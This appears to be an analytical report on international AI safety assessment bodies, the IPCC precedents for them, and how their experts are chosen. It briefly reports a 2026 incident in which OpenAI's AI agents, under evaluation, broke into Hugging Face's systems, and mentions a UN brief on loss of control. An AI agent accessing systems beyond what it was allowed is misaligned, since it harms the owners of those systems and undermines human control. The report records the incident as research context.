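# International scientific bodies on AI safety and their influence on the research agenda

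## What the bodies are and what they are asked to do

Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have set up several international groups of experts to review research on the risks of artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. Three matter most. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a recurring review of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, consists of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities in AI safety from meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026. Government AI safety institutes also run their own network, which works on methods of testing AI systems.

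These bodies write mainly for governments. But reviewing what scientists know about a subject also reveals what they do not know, and researchers and funders may take their next questions from those gaps. It is hard to establish whether they do. That depends partly on what each body's founders asked it to do, and the founding documents differ considerably on this.

### The basic terms

A *scientific assessment* is a structured judgement of existing research that a group of experts makes for decision-makers. The experts read studies that others have published and run no experiments of their own. They judge which studies are sound and state what the evidence supports and where it is insufficient. An assessment differs in its audience from a literature review, which scientists write for one another.

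A *standing body* has a continuing mandate and reports repeatedly, whereas a commission reports once and dissolves. The UN has created both kinds for AI. The Secretary-General convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and it finished its work in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed the standing scientific panel that now exists.

A *research agenda* is the set of questions that a field's researchers and funders consider most worth working on. It shows in the grants people apply for and the problems they give doctoral students, so a committee cannot create one just by publishing a list. *Agenda-setting influence* is a change in what scientists study that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the body. Such influence is hard to establish, because when more work follows a body's recommendation, the recommendation may have caused it, or the members may have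 noticed where the field was already heading.

Assessment bodies are easily confused with several other kinds of institution, and with open letters. A regulator, such as the European Commission when it enforces the EU's AI Act, can order a company to do something and fine it for refusing. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that companies adopt and auditors check. A research funder decides which projects get money. A joint laboratory, such as the particle physics centre CERN near Geneva, runs shared equipment and produces new results. An open letter collects signatures in support of a demand. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published one calling on AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Signatories need to agree only on the demand and do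 not have to explain how they weighed the evidence.

An assessment body describes evidence and can do none of the things that the first four do. Other people, who control budgets or laboratories, decide whether research then changes direction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its *FAQ* that it has no power to set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. This restraint is usually described as "policy-relevant but not prescriptive", which means that a body reports findings that bear on policy without recommending a policy. For example, its members may report that current tests miss a dangerous ability in AI models, but they may not tell governments to forbid the release of models until better tests exist.

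### The older assessments

The form is much older than AI safety, and four earlier examples will serve for comparison.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Its volunteer authors publish a full assessment every five to eight years, and government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

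The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, does similar work on species and ecosystems. Its best-known report, the 2019 Global Assessment, estimated that about a million animal and plant species face extinction.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to review their controls at least every four years in light of current knowledge. Three panels supply that knowledge: one on the ozone layer, one on environmental effects, and one on the technology and economics of substitutes.

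Since the early 1970s, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has convened working groups to judge whether particular substances and exposures can cause cancer. The groups grade how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how large the risk is, which is why processed meat and tobacco smoke are in the same category.

### The International AI Safety Report

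In November 2023 the UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support a report on the "state of the science" of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Bengio to summarise the best existing research without producing new material or making policy recommendations. The report was also to "identify areas of research priority", so from the start governments wanted advice on what scientists should study next as well as a summary of what they had found.

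Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a third in Paris. The UK government's notes on that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), list the three questions around which the writers organised the evidence: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. About 100 experts took part, including an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

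The writers concluded that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, so they added shorter "Key Updates" between editions, as the news site Transformer recounts in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that November, covered how researchers, companies and governments were trying to manage the risks.

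In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of the new UN Panel. They say its purpose is to help policymakers with an *evidence dilemma*: policy needs evidence, but the evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act. This gives the bodies a reason to report often, and also to care about research priorities, since one way to resolve the dilemma is to get the missing studies done sooner.

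### The UN Panel

The UN took longer to set up its own body and gave it a firmer legal footing. After the High-Level Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, member states committed to creating one in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. They negotiated the details for most of another year. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, which created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for governments and other interested parties.

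The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning...* (2025) sets out the panel's task. The members must issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They may also issue thematic briefs, each a short assessment of a single urgent subject, whenever they think it necessary. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and their co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

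This mandate is broader than the Bletchley statement because it covers opportunities as well as risks, but its function is narrower because it includes no request for research priorities. The closest the Assembly came was to encourage UN agencies to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build AI skills and capacity, including by conducting research. Even so, in its Preliminary Report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It has no duty to rank these gaps or to ask anyone to fill them.

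The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and delivered that report within about three months, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It called the report preliminary and, in a press release of 1 July 2026, promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief is about *loss of control*, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes the brief as an assessment of an incident that summer. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,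 a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief within months of the incident, a much faster pace than the IPCC's.

Before the UN Panel existed, some experts argued for having more than one body. Drawing on a July 2024 meeting of specialists, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), an American think tank, concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict too much for one framework to meet. It argued that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests. Nobody adopted this group's opinion as a plan, but the present arrangement looks rather like it. The UN Panel is a universal body that covers all civilian AI, and the International AI Safety Report is a smaller, older project that covers only frontier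 AI.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is the most directly connected to the research agenda because it was intended to be one. Singapore held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that Singapore organised the second meeting to drive public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio and colleagues hope that funders will use the consensus.

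For the 2026 text, the writers collected research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to rank research problems. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending, then revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The text covers only technical research on making AI safer, not policy research.

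The Singapore Consensus calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report, which is a fair description. It is only partly a scientific assessment, because it reviews existing work but also judges which studies are worth doing, and a review alone cannot settle that. In 2026, a companion report added ten principles for managing AI agents. Setting such principles is closer to what a standards body does.

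The bodies also share sources and people. The Singapore Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites it. Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. When all three name the same research problem, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

### The network of institutes

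The fourth body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), differs in kind from the first three. Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments and the public understand the risks.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),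 describes a later meeting in Seoul and a document on good practice in evaluation, which means testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves.

Several members carry out such tests themselves. The network therefore resembles a joint laboratory, and when it writes down common methods, it also does some of the work of a standards body. It may well influence research, but in a different way from a panel of reviewers, since its members employ researchers and can assign them problems.

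| Body | Who mandates it | How often it reports | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit; the UK commissions it | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between them | A review of evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them |
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, through resolution 79/325 | Once a year, plus thematic briefs as needed | A summary report on opportunities, risks and impacts; short briefs on urgent subjects |
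| Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as convener of the meetings | After each meeting, so far in 2025 and 2026 | A list of priorities for technical safety research; in 2026 also principles for managing AI agents |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Its member governments | After meetings | Shared practice and open questions in testing AI systems |

### Which of them are standing bodies

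The definition of a standing body has two parts, a continuing mandate and repeated outputs, and on AI the two have come apart.

The International AI Safety Report has by far the best publication record, with five publications between May 2024 and February 2026, but its mandate is weaker. At Bletchley, governments agreed to a single report, due before the next summit, although they also spoke of sustaining a shared understanding as capabilities grew. In 2025 the UK government said it would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and that Bengio would stay on as chair for that year. When the second edition appeared, the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the chair's office, International AI Safety Report (2026). The series therefore operates like a standing body but depends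 on governments, above all the UK's, to keep renewing their support. A British minister could withdraw the UK's support without an international vote, which could leave the series in need of a new host.

The Singapore Consensus is a series of two conferences, held a year apart, with a publication attached. The steering committee and the secretariat provide some continuity, and the second text builds on the first, but no mandate obliges anyone to hold a third meeting.

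The network of institutes is a standing body with permanent members and regular meetings, but its members changed its name and emphasis about thirteen months after the launch.

The UN calls its Panel a "standing" mechanism to distinguish it from the old Advisory Body. The mandate fits that label, since the General Assembly asked for a report every year and set no end date for the panel. So far the panel has produced one preliminary report and one thematic brief. Its funding is less secure than its mandate, because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. In the Preliminary Report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says the panel could not have done its work without them.

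The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The first members will still be in office then, because their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington.

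## How an assessment can change what scientists study

Most of the evidence on whether assessments change research comes from climate science, where the IPCC has had more than thirty years to influence what scientists study.

### What counts as influence

A scientific body influences the research agenda when it causes a change that would not have happened, or not so soon, without it. Measuring that influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the body, which nobody can observe. Even if governments had never set up a scientific panel, researchers would still read each other's papers, companies would still release products, and funders would still change their minds. If research would have moved to the same subject at the same time anyway, the panel had no influence on that move, however often people cite its reports.

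Suppose that with the panel, scientists publish 50 papers on a neglected subject in the year of its first report and 200 a year three years later. The panel's influence is the difference between that 200 and the number they would have published that year without the panel, not the increase of 150. If they would have published 200 anyway, the influence is zero. If they would have published only 120, it is 80 papers a year. If they would have taken six years to reach 200, the panel has brought the work forward by three years, which could matter a great deal in a field that moves as fast as AI.

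A panel's influence on a subject in a given year is the amount of research done on it minus the amount that would have been done without the panel. The difference can be negative, since researchers who take up one subject usually drop another. Only the first amount is observable, so measuring influence requires estimating the second.

A panel's influence also depends on what else would exist without it. The International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel and the Singapore Consensus share people and sources, so if one disappeared, researchers would probably get much the same message from the other two. Each could therefore have almost no influence by this definition, even if the three together had a lot.

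An assessment can influence policy without changing what scientists study. Beck and Mahony (2018) argue in *The politics of anticipation* that a low-emissions pathway in the IPCC's fifth assessment persuaded negotiators that the world could still limit warming to 2 °C, and so informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. An assessment can also attract publicity without affecting research. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming received media attention all over the world, as the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology notes, but that coverage shows what interested journalists, not whether scientists changed their work. Policy influence and publicity can each eventually lead to research, for instance when a worried parliament votes money for it. That research counts as the panel's influence if the money would not have come otherwise.

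A panel may have merely recorded an agenda that already existed, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. In that case, its list of priorities may match the research of the next ten years even if nobody read it.

### Routes from a report to the laboratory

An assessment could affect research in several ways, starting before the report is written. *Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston, 2018) describes how experts nominated by governments meet to draft the outline of an IPCC report, often with suggested chapter titles. Government delegates then amend and approve the outline before the IPCC selects the report's authors. Researchers whose subject has a chapter know that those authors will be looking for their papers.

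Petersen (2022), in *Disciplines*, reports that much of the climate literature follows the order of the IPCC's three working groups, from the physical science to the impacts of warming and then to responses. This is weak evidence that the IPCC shaped the research, because it is also the order of cause and effect, and scientists might have adopted it anyway. Petersen, who was a Dutch delegate to the IPCC, gives a better example involving sea level. For the 2007 assessment, the IPCC reorganised its chapters and gave modellers the central role, which made it harder to include evidence from the distant past about how fast ice sheets can collapse. The models gave a maximum rise of 59 centimetres by 2100, without allowing for faster melting in Greenland and Antarctica. The IPCC did not publish a plausible upper estimate of 2 metres until 2021, although the evidence from the distant past had been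 available for decades. The outline therefore affected the assessment, but showing that it affected research would also require evidence that fewer people studied ancient sea levels in the meantime. Petersen does report that funding for research on past climates grew as the IPCC gave it more weight.

A list of evidence gaps influences research more directly, because it gives researchers a respectable reason to propose a project and reviewers a reason to approve it. Early studies that Petersen cites found that IPCC discussions introduced new subjects into climate research in this way.

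An assessment can also influence research less conspicuously, through shared definitions and measures. If every group measures the same thing in the same way, newcomers can compare their results with everyone else's, which gives them a reason to join in. A panel that defines "loss of control" also partly decides which experiments count as studying it. According to Petersen, the IPCC's need for comparable results has been the main impetus in past decades for the projects in which climate modellers run the same experiment on different models.

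The IPCC's fifth assessment could use only papers that a journal had accepted by a cut-off date, so scientists who wanted their work included had to finish in time. Petersen reports a sharp increase in papers from one kind of climate-economic model ahead of each round of reports. Some of that increase may have come from scientists hurrying to publish what they would otherwise have published a year later. The pressure would work differently in AI because, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out, the International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to have passed peer review. An AI researcher who learned of a gap could fill it within months and still be in the next edition.

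Scientists also have personal reasons to want the IPCC to cite their work. A citation in an IPCC report brings standing, and lead authors gain advantages in publishing that make them more influential in the next round. Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, give the example of Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller with 73 publications cited in one volume of the fifth assessment. They infer that van Vuuren's career is organised around producing work for the IPCC to cite, partly because 93 percent of those publications appeared after the previous assessment. But each assessment concentrates on work since the last one, so we would expect a high figure for any productive scientist in the field. Van Vuuren has since ranked first in an analysis of the 107,000 publications that IPCC authors have cited since 1990, according to Utrecht University's *Detlef van Vuuren named climate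 scientist most cited by the IPCC*. The ranking shows how much recognition an author can gain, but not whether the prospect of it changed what the author studied.

Funders have the most power, because they can pay for research that nobody would otherwise do. They may read a report and decide that a gap deserves money, or want their own country's scientists to feature in the next one. Petersen cites work suggesting that in the 1990s the IPCC's influence helped to release money for reducing uncertainties in the physics of climate, but much less for studying the human side. If that is right, the IPCC affected how funding was divided between disciplines as well as the total.

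### How to tell the two worlds apart

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If work on a subject increases only after a panel has drawn attention to it, the panel could have caused the increase. If the increase began earlier, the panel did not start it but may have sped it up. The publication date is not always the right date to use, because IPCC authors discuss research gaps with each other for years before a report comes out, and those discussions can influence the literature before then.

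Citations show that researchers knew of a report but not why they chose their subject, because many scientists choose a subject first and then look for an authority to cite in the opening paragraph. A funding call that names the report is better evidence of influence, because it is a written record from the time that a funder tied money to the assessment. The funder might still have offered the same money under another heading.

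The most useful evidence would come from comparing the subjects a panel chose with similar subjects it did not choose. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) used this method in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* to study prizes, which also draw attention to a subject. Their data covered 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and more than 11,000 topics. They matched each topic associated with a prizewinner to five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize. The match used six measures, including the number of papers, citations and new scientists.

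They then calculated the gap between the two in each year *t*:

Δ*t* = log(*Yt*) − log(*Ỹt*)

Here *Yt* is the size of the prizewinning topic on one of the measures, and *Ỹt* is the average for its five matched topics. Ten years after the prize, the gap in the number of papers was about 0.335. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers than their matches. The gap opened in the year after the prize. Differences in funding did not explain it, at least among topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where records made it possible to check. But only 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

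Researchers could apply the same method to the gaps that a scientific panel lists, using the matched topics to estimate R₀. Jin and colleagues describe their result as a statistical relationship and do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. That caution applies at least as strongly to panels, because two topics may have identical histories even though experts, such as those on the panel, can already see that one is about to grow quickly. Scientists may also leave the matched topics for the one the panel listed, which would exaggerate the difference between them. A fairer comparison would use topics that the panel seriously considered and then dropped from its list. Drafts and review comments would identify these topics where a panel publishes them.

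Many other things could also influence AI research. Bommasani notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, weakly coordinates what people work on through the tracks in its call for papers and the kinds of work its reviewers value. Events can also influence research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, researchers had good reason to study how to contain agents, whether or not the UN Panel published a brief about it.

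### Citations of the IPCC's reports

*Exploring the impact of the IPCC Assessment Reports on science* (Vasileiadou, Heimeriks and Petersen, 2011) is the most direct attempt to measure the IPCC's effect across the whole of science. It statistically analyzes references in scientific publications to the IPCC's first four assessments, published between 1990 and 2007, to track how much scientists used each report and in which disciplines and countries.

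By this measure, the overall impact increased with each successive assessment, and growth in the number of climate papers did not account for the increase. The citations came disproportionately from the geophysical sciences and from Western and developed countries, although both imbalances shrank over time.

Vasileiadou and colleagues also thought the pattern of citations suggested that the references were "quite generic", which makes their spread across disciplines hard to interpret as agenda-setting. An agronomist, for example, may cite the IPCC for the statement that the world is warming and then describe a wheat experiment that was already under way. The IPCC may have been drawing more disciplines into climate research, or its reports may just have become the standard reference for a familiar fact. In 2022 Petersen, who co-wrote the study, took the wider spread as a sign that the assessments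 were increasingly shaping other disciplines. The citations are compatible with that but cannot establish it. More than a decade after the study's publication, Petersen still described it as one of very few to have tackled the question.

### Authors who filled the gaps themselves

Hughes and Paterson studied a much smaller group, the 279 people who produced the volume on reducing emissions in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and came closer to observing influence directly. At the group's first meeting, in July 2011, the report's managers invited each chapter team to consider what knowledge was missing and how to get the gaps filled in the published literature by October 2013. One lead author objected that it was inappropriate for the IPCC to skew research in this way, but the others seem to have gone along with the request.

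The IPCC team for the chapter on agriculture and forestry, apart from its review editors, wrote a joint article on how far land use could reduce emissions without harming food supplies, then cited it in the chapter. For four of the 17 authors, it was their only work cited in the volume. It is hard to believe that they would have written it together, at that time, if the IPCC had not assembled them.

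Hughes and Paterson also sent a survey to 275 authors and co-chairs and received 62 replies, or 23 percent. They were particularly interested in a core of 44 people who were highly cited in the volume or well connected in its co-author network. Of the core members who replied, 67 percent had published work to fill gaps identified during the fifth assessment, compared with 46 percent of other respondents. And 92 percent said that taking part in the IPCC had shaped their research to some extent. These percentages are based on few people, since only some of the 62 replies came from the core, and authors who had organised their work around the IPCC may have been the most willing to answer.

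The publication records show less of an effect. For the volume's authors as a whole, the number of cited publications per person did not grow after 2011. It grew by an average of one among the 14 core members who were new to the IPCC, but some increase was likely because Hughes and Paterson had selected many of them for being heavily cited in that volume. Collaboration changed more clearly. Among 95 authors with three to ten citations, the average number of co-authors rose by about 50 percent, although the number of cited publications fell slightly. So the IPCC seems to have affected whom these authors worked with, and which research gaps some of them chose to study, without making them publish more.

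### A report requested before there was much to report

The special report on 1.5 °C is a different kind of test, because governments asked for it before scientists had done much of the relevant work. The IPCC would have had little to report if it had only recorded the existing research agenda. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments resolved to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. They also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on what 1.5 °C of warming would mean and how the world could stay within that limit. The request surprised many scientists, according to Livingston.

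*Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) draws on interviews with people who wrote the report and on the documents behind it. It argues that 1.5 °C became a "boundary object", something two communities share but use for different purposes. For negotiators it stood for ambition, while scientists needed to turn it into questions they could study, which were fairly clear by September 2016. Those listed in *Scientists* (Pidcock, 2016) were how the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C would differ, how fast the economy would have to decarbonise, and whether it was feasible to remove enough carbon dioxide from the air.

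Funding followed quickly, with Britain's Natural Environment Research Council inviting proposals in July 2016 for research on 1.5 °C of warming. According to Carbon Brief's *UK unveils research priorities for 1.5C climate change goal*, a project had to feed directly into the IPCC's special report or supply evidence to the committee that advises the British government on its carbon budgets, and preferably both. The projects lasted only 12 months, which left the IPCC's authors time to use the results. Climate modellers also designed a new set of simulations, because many of the standard ones were unsuited to such a report.

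This funding call names an assessment, and the money came before the report. The research council was responding to the goal in the Paris Agreement, and British ministers needed advice on that goal in any case. Judging the IPCC's effect therefore means comparing what happened with two alternatives, one with the goal but no report and one with neither. With the goal alone, much of the new research would probably still have appeared, but more slowly. The report contributed a common set of questions and a date by which to answer them, which helped to organise work on a subject that governments had already chosen.

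The interviews cannot separate these causes very well. Livingston's interview guide included the question "What is the role of the IPCC in instigating research on 1.5?", which presupposes that it had one. Everyone who answered had helped write the report. Doing research and assessing it also overlapped closely. The Tyndall Centre's *The implications of global warming of 1.5°C and 2°C* describes a research programme on the same questions and mentions that Rachel Warren, a professor at the centre, was an author of the IPCC report.

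### How carbon removal entered the scenarios

The third climate case, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), shows how much can depend on a choice that looks technical. BECCS means growing plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, then burning them for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide underground. It became a standard assumption in the IPCC's scenarios when nobody had tried it on anything like the scale needed to affect the climate. Beck and Mahony reconstruct how this happened.

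The IPCC wrote its earlier scenarios as stories about society, starting with plausible trends in population and industry and working out what emissions would follow, leaving climate policy aside. In 2006 it decided to stop writing scenarios itself because it wanted to remain an assessor of research. Instead, it commissioned them from the groups that run integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and climate.

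The new method worked backwards from the year 2100. Experts would choose a few levels of radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre) for that year, and modellers would then look for ways to reach each level. This change probably allowed BECCS into the scenarios, because a pathway no longer had to be socially plausible as long as it was technically consistent and other groups could reproduce it.

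At a meeting in September 2007, the experts disagreed about whether the lowest level should be 2.9 or 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a pathway to 2.6, so it hardly represented the literature. Several scientists replied that leaving it out would itself be prescriptive, since governments would then have no assessment of such a future to discuss. The group that produced the pathway had doubts about its feasibility, and a special committee examined its logic and calculations. Meanwhile, an EU-funded project invited the two main European modelling teams to try to reach 2.6, and two other groups also tried. All four succeeded by relying on BECCS. The committee recommended the pathway, and it became one of the standard set.

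Modellers elsewhere could now take the pathway as a starting point for their own work. Beck and Mahony, whose argument is mostly about policy, conclude that the IPCC made a speculative technology legitimate and brought it into political debate. Petersen, citing several other studies, argues that these models also restricted the questions scientists asked, because they were so central to the IPCC's account of how to reduce emissions. The models calculate the cheapest path under a carbon price. Changes in how people live do not fit easily into such a calculation, and Beck and Mahony report that the scenarios excluded or marginalised them. If researchers neglected those subjects as a result, the IPCC reduced the amount of research on them. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect because the papers it affected were never written.

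### Did the authors only follow the modellers and funders?

A sceptic can explain all of this without giving the IPCC much credit. The pathway to 2.6 existed before the experts met to choose one. Policymakers wanted it, the EU paid teams to reproduce it, and the models selected BECCS because its estimated cost was low once the carbon price was high enough. The modellers also promoted their own methods energetically. Governments chose the 1.5 °C figure, and national funders paid for the work on it. On this view, the IPCC was just where interested parties met, and without it they would have met somewhere else. Beck and Mahony accept that the IPCC was not solely responsible for the heated debate over the pathway.

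A panel can influence research without inventing anything, though the objection is right about where the ideas came from. One group's exploratory calculation is a minor item in the literature, but many more people have a reason to work with it once it becomes one of a handful of standard pathways. The sceptic is right only if some other body would otherwise have made the same selection, at about the same time and with the same authority. The EU might have made the 2.6 pathway important to European modellers, but it is less obvious that the EU could have made it standard for everyone.

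The observations by Hughes and Paterson also count against the sceptic's view. The managers of an IPCC report asked scientists to get gaps filled by a given date, and some of those scientists did so and said so. This can be explained without a funder or outside modeller. Many of these scientists would probably have published something similar eventually, as the sceptic can answer, but the IPCC would still have changed the timing, and the definition includes work that would otherwise not have been done so soon.

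The size of the effect remains unknown. The climate studies provide good evidence that the IPCC has coordinated researchers, hurried them, and helped some existing ideas at the expense of others. They provide much weaker evidence that it has started new lines of research by itself, and they don't estimate R₀ for any subject. They also suggest that the effect begins with the IPCC's authors and spreads to other researchers. The emissions volume had a core group of 44 people, of whom 27 were European and 17 were economists. Members of this group were the best placed both to identify gaps in the research and to fill them.

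## Who is chosen and who chooses them

Studies of the IPCC suggest that an assessment changes research mainly through the people who write it. If so, whoever picks those people has some say in what scientists study next. The UN Panel, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus have quite different ways of choosing their experts.

### How people get a seat

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the open call for the UN Panel ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. That is about 65 for every seat. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists the eligible fields, which ranged from machine learning and AI safety to health, climate, ethics and risk assessment. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and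 Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed all of them for three years. Paraguay and the United States voted against the appointments. The US delegate complained to the Assembly about the "nontransparent way" of choosing the members, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Assembly voted on a finished list, so Guterres and the reviewers had in practice already made the choice.

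The UN General Assembly set fairly loose rules for choosing the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Resolution 79/325 places two firm limits on membership: no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The Assembly also asked for "geographical and gender balance", an interdisciplinary perspective and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, but it set no quota for women or for any region. It told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments, but no government has a right to a seat. The rule for co-chairs is stricter, with one required to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs.

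Britain picked Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and the writers then joined by invitation. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides the chair. Nearly all work in North America or Europe, at universities, think tanks and research nonprofits. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing.

Governments take part through the advisory panel, to which each invited country or organisation could nominate one person. The UK government's July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 nominees, about two-thirds of whom worked for governments or international organisations. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, while Brazil and India nominated computer science professors. The advisers comment on drafts and promote the findings at home, but they do not control the text, for which the chair has ultimate responsibility.

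People join the Singapore Consensus by taking part in a conference. The steering committee that Bengio and colleagues list in the 2026 edition is geographically narrow, with five members from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. The wider group of contributors includes people from the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry, the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and most of the large AI companies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the media and promotes the digital industry, supplied most of the secretariat, and Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute supplied the rest.

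### The members of the UN Panel

The UN Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The table sorts the members by nationality into the UN's regional groups. Türkiye and the United States are in the Western group, as they are for UN elections.

| UN regional group | Members of the UN Panel | UN member states in the group |
|---|---|---|
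| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |

The Western group has 15 percent of the UN's member states but 37.5 percent of the seats. The International AI Safety Report has a much narrower geographic spread of writers.

Members' nationalities don't always show where they work, because researchers move. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight of the 25 members from outside the Western group teach at universities in Western Europe or North America. They include four of the panel's eight Africans: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg. Two members are listed as Americans, but eight hold posts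 at American universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most the affiliation rule allows.

Counting only their main jobs, 26 of the 40 are academics and seven work for companies. Three are at public or state-backed research organisations, such as CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Ressa runs a news site, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan works for PATH, a global health nonprofit. The biographies of the other two give no employer.

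The members' disciplines are less varied than the resolution's word "multidisciplinary" might suggest. About 32 members are computer scientists or AI specialists. The remaining eight are two physicists, a physician, an economist, a philosopher, a journalist, a scholar of children's rights online and a specialist in AI governance. Some of these labels are debatable. The economist, Leslie Teo, for example, now leads development of a language model for Southeast Asia.

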